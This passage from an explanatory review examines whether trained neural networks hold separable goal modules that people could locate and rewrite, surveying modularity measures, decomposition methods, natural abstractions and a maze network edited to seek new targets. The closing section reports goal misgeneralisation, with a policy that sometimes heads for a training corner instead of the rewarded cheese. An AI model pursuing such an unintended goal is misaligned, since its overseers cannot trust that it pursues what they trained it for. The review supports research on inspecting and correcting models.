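Other divisions score lower. Moving one triangle's connected corner into the other triangle's module lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six points in one module gives exactly 0. Without the joining edge, the two triangles would score 0.5, the maximum for any division into two modules.

To score a whole network, researchers search for the division with the highest Q. This search can find communities in a network that has none, because with so many possible divisions, some will score well by chance. Peixoto (2021) demonstrated this in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, using random networks of 1,000 points with five edges per point. A division chosen at random scored close to zero, but the division with the highest Q scored much higher. In one example, it split a network with no communities into 15 apparently clear ones.

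The search can also miss modules, because in a connected network it can't find more than √(2E) of them, where E is the number of edges. In one of Peixoto's examples it merged 30 real communities into 18. A goal module might be small compared with the rest of the network, so the search could miss it.

### Turning a neural network into a graph

Computing Q also requires representing the network as a graph, which means deciding what counts as a connection and how strong each one is. Researchers usually measure strength by the absolute size of the weight, which ignores much of what the network does.

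For example, suppose two units in one module always have the same activation, a, and both feed a unit in another module, through weights of 5 and −5. The receiving unit gets 5a − 5a = 0 from them. The graph contains two strong connections between the modules, but together they transmit no signal.

Biases cause a similar problem. Many networks use units that output zero unless their total input, including the bias, is positive. If the signals reaching such a unit never add up to more than 10 and its bias is −20, the unit always outputs zero, but its connections still count in full when modularity is measured.

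The Safety Camp team used Q because it had no better measure. Researchers can build the graph from a network's weights, from how strongly units respond to one another, or from how often they are active together, and the team saw no deep reason to prefer any of these. In the team's early work, whether a network counted as significantly modular sometimes seemed to depend on whether the graph was based on weights or responses.

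### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made the best-known attempt to measure modularity in ordinary networks. They used the *normalised cut*, or n-cut, instead of Q, as had an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). For a division into clusters X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of connections leaving Xᵢ) / (total weight of connection ends in Xᵢ).

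A low n-cut means the network is modular. For the two triangles, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster, here 14%.

Filan and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for a way to divide a network into 12 clusters with a low n-cut. They then made 50 copies of each trained network, randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of the copies, and ran the same algorithm on them. This controls for lucky divisions, because the algorithm has the same chance to find them in the copies. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the result is significant at the 2% level.

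They first trained small fully connected networks, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. All ten networks trained in the plainest way scored as more modular than every one of their shuffled copies. They then compared six large, publicly available networks, which other researchers had trained to classify photographs, with 100 shuffled copies each. All six also scored as more modular than their copies, though the result was slightly weaker for Inception-V3.

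But the margins were small. The table converts some of their n-cuts into the share of connection weight that leaves a cluster.

| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Weight leaving a cluster | Same, shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
| Small network, digits, with dropout and 90% of weights removed | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
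| VGG-16, photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

The plain digit network is reliably more clustered than chance, but a typical cluster is hardly a module, because about five-sixths of its connection weight goes to other clusters. Inception-V3 comes much closer to having modules, but its shuffled copies are almost as modular. Its engineers designed it with separate branches, and training seems to have added very little modularity.

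The result also depended on the type of network and the details of training. After Filan and colleagues removed most of the weights, none of 40 small convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image) was more modular than all its shuffled copies. Before weight removal, weight decay nearly eliminated the effect in fully connected networks, leaving it significant in one of ten, but produced it in all ten comparable convolutional networks.

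The number of clusters mattered less, except when there were only two. With four, seven or ten clusters, at least 37 of 40 fully connected networks scored as more modular than all 320 of their shuffled copies, but with two clusters none did. So there was no sign of a single division running through the whole network, such as one might picture between goals and skills.

Filan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the clustering. Networks that had to add two digits shown side by side were more clustered, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks that saw the same digit twice. This fits the idea that separate subtasks encourage separate parts. But networks also became clustered when they memorised 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. That task has no obvious subtasks, so a network can score as modular without dividing its work in a way a person would recognise.

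### Do the clusters do separate jobs?

The n-cut measures structural modularity, which Béna and Goodman's experiments showed is a poor guide to function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested what the clusters do. They divided networks into clusters, using either the weights or the correlations between units' activations, and split each cluster by layer. Then they compared each piece with 19 random groups of units of the same size from the same layer.

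One test was to switch off each piece and measure how much accuracy the network lost. More pieces were unusually important than chance would predict, but the typical piece often wasn't. On average, switching off a piece reduced accuracy more than switching off a random group in VGG-16, but slightly less in ResNet-18 and less in a smaller VGG network trained on tiny images.

Another test was to search for an image that excites a whole group of units at once. Clusters usually responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the units in a cluster detect related features.

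The test closest to functional modularity measured whether switching off a cluster of units harmed the recognition of some image classes much more than others, as it would if the cluster served only to recognize dogs. Hod and colleagues found almost no sign of this, and on average the clusters were less specific to particular classes than random groups of units. The clusters may still have had separate functions that many classes rely on, such as detecting textures or edges. But nobody could have used them to remove one of the network's abilities and leave the others intact.

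A footnote in the team's 2022 list of experiments raises a further doubt. According to Daniel Filan, it says, the researchers found no more modularity than chance would produce when they reran their experiments with a different measure. The footnote doesn't name the measure or give any figures. The published papers don't resolve the matter, because they kept the normalised cut as the basis for finding clusters and varied other things. Filan and colleagues varied the number of clusters and the way they converted convolutional filters into connection strengths, and Hod and colleagues varied the graph. The safest conclusion is that ordinary networks are often slightly more modular than chance by the normalised cut, and that this may not hold for other measures.

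### Ducks and shadows

The Safety Camp team thought a better measure should track the information that parts exchange. Counting the numbers that pass between units isn't enough, because a unit may respond only to whether a signal is positive. However many decimal places the signal has, it gives that unit one bit if it is positive half the time, and only about 0.47 bits if it is positive nine times out of ten.

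The standard tool is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the state of one part, B, helps to predict the state of another, C:

I(B; C) = Σ P(b) P(c | b) log₂ [P(c | b) / P(c)],

summed over all pairs of states b and c. It doesn't measure communication, however. The team imagined a network that counts the ducks in a picture and, entirely separately, the shadows. Many of the shadows belong to ducks, so the counts are correlated even if the two parts exchange no signals.

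Suppose half the pictures contain one duck and its shadow, and the other half contain neither. Each count is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two counts always agree. Their mutual information is one bit, the maximum possible, although the parts never communicate.

Subtracting whatever both parts could have got from the picture removes too much. Suppose B computes a third of an input number, and C adds B's answer to the original number. For an input of 12, B gives 4 and C gives 16. C uses B's answer, but that answer follows from the input, so subtracting everything the input explains leaves nothing shared between B and C.

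The team proposed solving this by setting B to a value it wouldn't normally have for that input and watching C. They would draw the values from B's usual range, but independently of the input. If they set B to 5 in the arithmetic example, C changes to 17, so information passes from B to C. If they set the duck counter to 1 for an empty picture, the shadow counter still gives 0. In the formula, P(c | b) becomes P(c | do(b)), where "do" means that someone has set B to b rather than observed it there. For the ducks and shadows, P(c | do(b)) equals P(c), so the logarithm and the measured exchange are both zero.

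This was only a building block for a measure of modularity. The team had checked it only on a simple thought experiment about coin tosses, and didn't know how to apply it when two parts span several layers and send signals both ways. The team also sketched a score that would compare the average information exchanged between two parts, across all possible ways of dividing the network in two, with the information exchanged under the best division. But even 20 units can be divided in two in 524,287 ways, so for a real network researchers would have to sample divisions or use a substitute that takes less computation. The score would also need a correction for very small parts, which exchange little information simply because they are small. The team hadn't worked out that correction, which would matter a great deal in a search for a small goal module.

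### Removing one subject from a language model

Researchers can also test whether two abilities are separate without using a general score, by trying to remove one and seeing what happens to the other. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) did this in *Modularity in Transformers* with Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. For each type of text, they compared how active each neuron was on that text and on a general collection. They then removed the neurons most specific to that type until the model's accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) fell by about a fifth. This usually took a few per cent of the neurons they considered.

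The table gives the accuracy that remained for four types of text, as a percentage of the original.

| Neurons removed for | Code | Biology | Philosophy papers | European Parliament proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Biology | 100 | 78 | 97 | 97 |
| Philosophy papers | 97 | 94 | 78 | 44 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 100 | 100 | 98 | 78 |

Code and biology show a clear double dissociation in a model that was not trained to be modular. This is better evidence of functional modularity than anything found in the image networks.

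In the philosophy row, however, removing the neurons chosen for philosophy papers did far more damage to the parliamentary text than to philosophy, so these neurons evidently did something other than store philosophy. Removing neurons chosen for one subject also hurt performance on related subjects. When Pochinkov and colleagues removed neurons for a collection of medical papers, accuracy on professional medicine questions dropped to 65% of its original level.

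A loss of a fifth is also far from removal. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to remove 80% of an image model's accuracy on one class of images, the damage became much less confined to that class. They suspected this was because the model's attention layers, which they had left alone, still carried strong signals about the class. If so, the ability was only partly located in the neurons they could remove.

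Some of the apparent specialisation wasn't learned. In untrained models with random weights, the overlap between the neurons that responded most to different types of text followed a pattern similar to the trained model's. Different texts contain different words, which will excite different neurons in any network. Training changed the pattern in sensible ways, such as sometimes increasing the overlap between similar subjects. But a list of neurons that respond to biology doesn't show that the model has a biology module.

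### From neurons to directions

These studies treated modules as groups of neurons. In 2022, a commenter made the Safety Camp team doubt this approach, and the team began to consider defining modules in terms of directions in activation space. The change could matter because the separate machinery in Saha and colleagues' networks appeared only in combinations of units.

Bushnaq and several collaborators put the idea into practice. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, described a way to rewrite a network's activations in new coordinates before looking for modules. It works in four steps:

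1. Find the directions in which each layer's activations vary, and drop those with almost no variation.
2. Measure how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer. Drop those with no effect, and rotate the coordinates so that each direction should affect as few others as possible.
3. Estimate the strength of every remaining interaction, averaged over the data.
4. Search the resulting graph for modules, using a version of Q.

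This fixes the problem of the weights 5 and −5. The two sending units always have equal activations, so the difference between them never varies, and the first step drops it. The receiving unit responded only to that difference, so the false connection disappears.

The method worked fairly well on two small networks, one that did modular arithmetic and one that classified images. It found directions that mattered to the computation, and in the image network they interacted more sparsely than directions from a standard statistical method. On two language models, GPT-2 small and a much smaller model trained on children's stories, it brought no substantial improvement. The interactions remained fairly dense, and the directions were no easier to interpret.

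This doesn't show that language models lack modules. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but there is good reason to think networks can represent more by using overlapping directions for features that seldom occur together. If language models do this, no rotation of the coordinates will give each feature its own axis.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and others then tried dividing the weights themselves. *Parameter decomposition* writes a network's weights as a sum of components and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of them. The following small example has two inputs and two outputs:

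| | Whole network | = Component A | + Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to output 1 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, −1 |
| Weights to output 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |

On the input (1, 1), component A outputs (6, 6) and component B outputs (0, 0). On (1, −1), A outputs (0, 0) and B outputs (2, −2). A network given only these two inputs would use one component at a time. But each of its weights is partly A and partly B, so removing weights or units one by one would never reveal the division.

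Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, users had to guess in advance how many components an input needs, and the method relied on rough estimates of each component's importance (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*).

The stochastic version uses smaller components, each of which reads one direction in a layer and writes to one direction in the next. For every input, a small helper network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1, and the component is then multiplied by a random number between g and 1. This leaves the component unchanged if g = 1 and can shrink it by any amount if g = 0. Training pushes the importances down while requiring the output to stay the same, so a component should end up with a high importance only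 if it is necessary for that input. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models this way, including two on which the earlier method had failed, but they did not test it on a language model.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did so with a successor. In addition to random shrinking, their method uses an adversary, a search for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal does the most damage. Without the adversary, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training example and reproduce the network's answers like a lookup table, without reflecting anything inside the network. The adversary makes this harder because such components would interfere with one another as soon as several were switched on together.

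The model had four layers and 67 million weights. The method used about 10,000 components in total and an average of 205, or 2%, for each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed it between half and four times as many components, the total it used hardly changed, whereas rival methods that decompose activations kept splitting their features further when allowed more. This stability suggests that the components reflect real divisions in the network. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets.

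The components that Bushnaq and colleagues found also spanned divisions that engineers had built into the network. A language model's attention layers, which move information between words, consist of parallel units called heads, and researchers have often treated each head as a part with its own function. In the layer they studied most closely, every component that directs attention spanned several heads. For instance, attention to the previous word was spread across several heads.

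They also provide a newer removal test. After reading an opening angle bracket, a "u", a comma and a "v", the model gave the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing just two components cut this to 0.046, and much of the probability moved to other closing marks. The model still predicted that something would close, but no longer identified the correct mark. So a very small part of the network can hold a specific piece of an ability.

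The whole ability involved more components. In a lenient test, 14 components seemed to be enough to predict the bracket, but they failed completely when the adversary could interfere with the others. The model also gave the closing bracket some probability straight after the "u", and a stricter test kept 162 components for that prediction. Some of the components involved are also active almost all the time. One that helps the model look back at recent words was active on more than 99% of tokens, so removing it would disturb much more than brackets.

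Bushnaq and colleagues also changed one component's output so that the model would complete all emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but they had picked an unusually easy case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

The decomposition is still imperfect. When the model ran on only the components each input supposedly needed, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A stronger adversary could also ruin the output by removing components that were meant to be unimportant. A list of 10,000 small components also doesn't show whether they form larger modules. Bushnaq and colleagues had a method for grouping them but did not tune it carefully and seldom used the groups, because the small components were usually easy enough to interpret.

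### Could these methods detect a goal module?

These studies examined networks that classify images or predict text, and tried to separate one skill or subject from another. None looked for the small, replaceable goal part that version 1 predicts.

A score for the whole network could easily miss a goal module. In the plain digit network, about 84% of a typical cluster's connection weight leaves the cluster. If one of the 12 clusters became perfectly isolated and the others stayed the same, the average would fall only to 77%. A goal module with a hundredth of the network's units would probably sit inside a larger cluster and hardly affect the score. So a network's modularity score, whether low or high, doesn't show whether it contains a goal module.

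The removal experiments have a different limitation. Pochinkov and colleagues found the neurons for biology by comparing text about biology with other text. A network that always pursues the same goal may use the machinery for that goal on every input, so there would be no inputs without it to compare against. Parameter decomposition can find components that are always in use, but to learn whether one of them held a goal, researchers would have to change it and see whether the network pursued a different goal just as skilfully.

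The evidence weakens the reason for expecting goals to be separate by default. A goal module would be a natural guess if ordinary training generally divided networks into self-contained parts, but the clusters in the image networks are either barely separate or owe most of their separation to the engineers' design. The language models do contain specialised parts, but these overlap with other parts and depend on components that the whole network shares. A goal could still be an exception, but version 1 would then need a reason why training treats goals differently from skills, and training on an objective that never changes puts little pressure on the network to keep the goal separate.

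## Do the parts of a network match the concepts people use?

People can write a new goal into a goal module only if they can state the goal in concepts they share with the AI, such as "coin" or "what the user wants". The natural abstraction hypothesis led Wentworth and the Safety Camp team to hope for such shared concepts.

### A few numbers for 10²⁴ atoms

*Identification of Natural Modularity*, a 2022 project that Wentworth guided, illustrates the hypothesis with a pinball machine. The steel ball contains about 10²⁴ atoms, each with its own position and velocity. A player knows almost none of these numbers but can predict the ball's path from a few others, such as its velocity and diameter. The rest of the machine doesn't depend on the atomic details either, so two balls with the same size, weight and motion will bounce off a bumper in the same way.

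*Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on LessWrong, divides the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that most physical systems have short summaries like this, which contain everything about the system that matters far away from it. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use.

Wentworth's main reason for expecting different minds to agree is chaos. *The Plan* for 2025 gives the example of a gas in a box, where every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. An error of one part in 10²⁰ that doubled with each collision would be as large as the velocity itself after 67 collisions, which takes well under a millionth of a second in air. After that, the only useful facts are those that collisions don't change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box.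 A superintelligence faces the same limit, so it has reason to track the same three numbers as a human physicist.

### From parts of the world to parts of a network

The Safety Camp team used the hypothesis to connect the structure of the world to the structure of networks. The argument has five steps:

1. The ball affects the rest of the machine only through a few numbers, so those numbers are the interface between the two.
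2. Whatever lies behind an interface can change without disturbing the rest. An engineer can move a bumper without altering the ball.
3. Changes in the world therefore tend to arrive one part at a time. A habitat can get warmer while its terrain stays the same.
4. A network with a separate module for each part has to adjust only one module after such a change. It adapts faster, so selection favours it.
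5. People divide the world at the same interfaces, so the network's modules should match human concepts.

Wentworth had already written in October 2021 that the modularity of the environment would follow from the natural abstraction hypothesis. He also expected to find theorems showing that evolved agents tend to have goals whose inputs are natural abstractions. People's goals seem to work this way. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, and has no preferences about the quantum fields that make it up. If an AI's goal also took "tree" as an input, people could understand the goal and change it.

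The third step is weaker than it looks, because two parts of the world that can change separately may not usually do so. Winter brings cold, short days, snow and a shortage of food together, so an animal might do better with one mechanism for winter than with four separate ones. This is Altenberg's objection again, that modules speed up adaptation only if they match the changes that occur. The fourth step depends on the adaptation argument, so it has the same difficulties about which networks selection would favour.

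### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who talk about natural abstractions in networks may mean any of the following:

- Different networks learn similar concepts.
- Each concept has an identifiable representation, such as a direction in activation space.
- The boundary of the concept is also a boundary between computing parts.

The three memories for a door and a key, from the discussion of Nayebi's theorem, show that networks can share concepts without giving each one a fixed direction or having separate computing parts. All three memories contain the same two facts, so in that sense they share concepts. Only the memories with separate units and mixed units give each fact a fixed direction that someone could find and push. Even separate units don't establish a boundary between computing parts, because the rest of the network might use both units in every calculation.

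Version 4 of the hope is about boundaries, but most of the theory is about shared concepts. Three alignment researchers who reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023 divided it into nine claims, none of which concerns how a network divides its computation. One of the nine is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A mind observing a spinning gear could track its speed ω and temperature T, or it could track any of infinitely many mixtures of the two, such as ω²T³. If every mind chose its own mixtures, two minds could have the same information about the gear and no concept in common.

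### When can two minds translate a concept?

The reviewers also pointed out that Wentworth's theorems mostly described what happens at infinite distances, while the concepts people care about apply at ordinary ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and said the finite case had been harder than expected.

Natural latents are his answer. A *latent* is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

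- **Mediation:** Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is small.

Temperature meets both conditions if X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated chunks of a gas. A thermometer in either chunk gives nearly the same reading, and once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other.

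Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be worked out from either chunk alone, so it is something the two chunks share. Bob's latent must account for everything they share, so it determines Alice's latent.

The result still holds when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Which side was more common is almost redundant, because seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch. So a mind that thinks only about the coin's bias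 also has the information for the cruder concept "mostly heads".

They also proved that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob might use X₁, the exact state of every molecule in the first chunk, as his latent, or he might use X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

But this Bob also shows that the guarantee is of little help to someone looking inside a network. The temperature follows from his list of molecules, but he has no variable for temperature and may never have calculated it. The reviewers had made a similar point about the earlier theorems with an example from cryptography. A one-way function can scramble a message so that all the information is still there but nobody can feasibly recover it, and this is still a perfect translation under the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell do argue informally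 that a system with limited room to pass information along will often represent a natural latent directly, because it is the smallest variable that connects the observations.

The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same observations. The reviewers imagined two particles that are either both on the right or both on the left. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its midpoint and separation instead, and then only the midpoint shows the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives minds a strong reason to divide the world into nearby patches. The reviewers weren't convinced, since the midpoint is a reasonable thing to use.

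Some ordinary concepts don't fit the definition well. A commenter asked about the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, none of them on its own shows that there are three things.

### Do independently trained networks agree?

Much of the evidence on shared concepts concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, networks represent things more similarly as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text, which suggests they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

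Researchers often test this by measuring *neighbour overlap*. They give photographs to a vision model and captions of the same photographs to a language model. For each photograph, they list the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, do the same with the captions in the language model, and count the matches. If three of the ten neighbours match, the photograph's overlap is 0.3. Two random lists of ten from a thousand photographs would have an average overlap of 0.01.

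*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the agreement between vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions in human judgments. This is encouraging because retargeting needs concepts that networks share with people, not only with each other.

Other tests suggest that the agreement is rather coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models agree about broad classes almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but not about which members of a class are most alike. So they might agree that ducks differ from swans without agreeing on which ducks resemble each other. More detailed captions helped, but only up to a point. The study also found that among recent language models, those that reason better no longer agree more closely with vision models.

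That last finding may depend on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, although agreement between vision and language models remains well below agreement between models of the same kind. Language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) proposes correcting for this by treating the measured similarity as the underlying similarity multiplied by a reliability factor for each model. For example, if the underlying similarity is 0.8 and the reliability factors are 0.9 for the vision model and 0.5 for the language model, the measured similarity would be only 0.36.

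Researchers also dispute how far the agreement extends. Neighbour overlap looks only at the most similar items, while another measure, *centred kernel alignment*, compares the similarities between all pairs. Large networks can look alike by chance, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this. After the correction, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but the growth in centred kernel alignment mostly disappeared, which suggests that networks share local neighbourhoods but not overall structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction could have caused the disappearance, because it applies to the best match among many pairs of layers. They consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found agreement about overall structure, but that agreement weakened substantially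 under stricter tests of whether the distances match.

These studies make it likely that networks trained on human photographs and text share many broad concepts. They don't show that the networks store or use those concepts in the same way. Both measures ignore rotations, so the memory with separate units for the door and the key would score as identical to the one with mixed units. A network that kept every concept in its own module could score as a perfect match for a network with no modules.

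### Finding one concept inside a network

Retargeting requires people to find a particular concept in a particular network. Some of the components that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a small language model had recognisable roles, such as those involving opening brackets or the word "it", so people can identify how a network represents at least some of what it has learned. But these concepts are much simpler than anything people would want an AI to pursue.

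In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried to find natural latents in a real network. They spent three to four months on an image editor that would change latents inside an image generator to make edits such as moving one person's head. It didn't work very well, they learned little from the failure, and they came to regard the project as a pretty major mistake. Wentworth thought the results were about as good as in an earlier experiment on a small digit network, where the aim had only been to move things around in some natural way.

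Wentworth's yearly plans present this as the main unsolved problem. *The Plan* for 2023 divides the work into finding which structures in the world are natural abstractions and finding which structures inside a trained system are its natural units. Wentworth hoped for a "grand theorem" showing that selection makes the internal structures match the external ones. People could then find out what a network's parts stand for without first guessing whether to look at neurons or directions.

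Two years later, most of the progress was on the first part. *The Plan* for 2025 calls natural latents a major foothold but acknowledges that they reveal much more about what information a system has to pass around than about how the system represents it. It says the question of how the structure of the world ends up inside a network is "wide open". Some readers thought even this was too optimistic. One felt that natural latents lumped together very different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy.

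### A concept can be shared and still be too fuzzy

The critic who imagined the 18th-century altruist thought an AI's concepts could be too vague to serve as targets even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, because a system learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. For example, an AI that learns to predict which answers users will accept needs some idea of what users want. But "what users want" and "what users approve of" lead to almost the same predictions during training, so the AI may never separate the two. Retargeting wouldn't help, because it points the search at the concept the AI already has and doesn't improve that concept. Charlie Steiner raised a related worry, that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions.

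Wentworth gives a partial reply in *The Plan* for 2023, arguing that approximate concepts are fine as long as they are approximately right everywhere. Let U be how good a plan really is and V how good it is according to the AI's concept. If U and V never differ by more than ε, and the AI chooses the plan with the highest V, that plan's U is within 2ε of the best plan's U. For example, suppose ε is 1 and the best plan has a U of 10. Its V is at least 9, so the plan the AI chooses also has a V of at least 9, and therefore a U of at least 8.

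The guarantee fails if the concept is badly wrong about even one available plan. If some strange plan has a V of 50 and a U of −100, the AI will choose it. Wentworth recognises this, so he insists on concepts that are accurate in every situation. But the critic's objection still stands, because training does little to make a system accurate about situations it never encounters there.

The critic suggested making the target part of the training signal at every step, so that the AI has to refine the concept as it becomes more capable. This might work, but the trainers would need their own precise specification of the target. Natural abstractions had appealed partly because trainers would be able to use the AI's own concept instead of writing such a specification.

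### Where the boundaries fall

Version 4 itself claims that a network's modules have the same boundaries as natural abstractions. This is hard to test, partly because nobody has a good definition of a natural boundary. *Identification of Natural Modularity* proposes that a graph naturally divides into k modules if exactly one division into k modules has the lowest n-cut. It tries this on a deck of cards, with an edge between any two cards that share a suit or a value. Dividing by suit is the only way to get the lowest n-cut with four modules, so the deck naturally divides into four. It doesn't naturally divide into two, because three ways of pairing the suits tie for the lowest n-cut.

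The project also lists 13 as natural, because people can sort a deck by value, but this doesn't follow from the definition. Sorting by value gives an n-cut of 10.4, and so does splitting three of the suits into three groups each and the fourth into four. The definition therefore misses one of the two divisions any card player would recognise. It also fails when edges have different weights, as they do in a neural network, because tiny differences in weight can make one division the best even if many others are almost as good.

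In small networks, such as the retina networks and Soligo and colleagues' agents, the boundaries between parts sometimes follow the structure of the task, but producing those boundaries took a special penalty. In ordinary networks, the evidence for a match is weaker. The clusters that Hod and colleagues studied didn't match classes such as dogs, and Pochinkov and colleagues could separate code from biology much more cleanly than philosophy from parliamentary proceedings.

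*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether models that share concepts also share parts. It found that language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, and not in the later computations that turn it into an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from the models' common design rather than from what they learned about the world.

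Version 4 therefore has little support outside small networks trained under special conditions. These studies don't refute it, because they didn't train several networks on the same world, divide each one by what its parts do, and check whether the divisions match. Evidence that networks share concepts, however strong, can't show that the divisions match. It better supports version 6, the hope that people can read and change goal information without a module, because version 6 requires a concept people can find and recognise but no boundary around it.

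## Has anyone found and rewritten a goal or search process in a game-playing network?

The most direct way to test versions 1 and 2 is to find the goal or planning process inside an ordinarily trained game-playing network, change it, and see how the network plays. Researchers have done parts of this in mazes, chess and the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A mouse with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward for reaching cheese, which they always placed in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. As with the red doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, the training didn't settle whether the network would pursue the cheese or the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to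 the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

Mini and colleagues first tested whether they could predict if the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was near the corner, few steps from the split, or close to the split in a straight line. The straight-line effect is odd, because walls can make a short straight line into a long walk, and Mini and colleagues were less confident about it than about the effect of the number of steps. They concluded that the network has more than one goal and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

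### One activation out of 32,768

About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works as a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels whose activity changed with the cheese's position.

To test this, they ran the network on one maze while replacing the values of the 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. This suggests that the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, but also carry some other information, since otherwise the second figure should have been about zero.

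They then edited the map by hand. Setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5 was often enough to send the mouse to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. This required no retraining. To measure how well it worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n moves that lead straight to the square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step route with exactly those scores, the mouse would have a 1.3% or 2.6% chance of getting there without a single wrong move (though it could still turn back after a mistake).

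Real cheese attracted the mouse more reliably than either edit did. The edits were also less effective for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, so they worked best where the mouse tended to go anyway.

### Is that a module?

Mini and colleagues described the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Editing all 11 channels worked less well than moving the cheese. If the cheese affected behaviour only through those channels, the two should have worked about equally well, so the researchers took the gap as a sign of other cheese-seeking mechanisms they hadn't found. The edit itself could also explain part of the gap, since raising one number per channel only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

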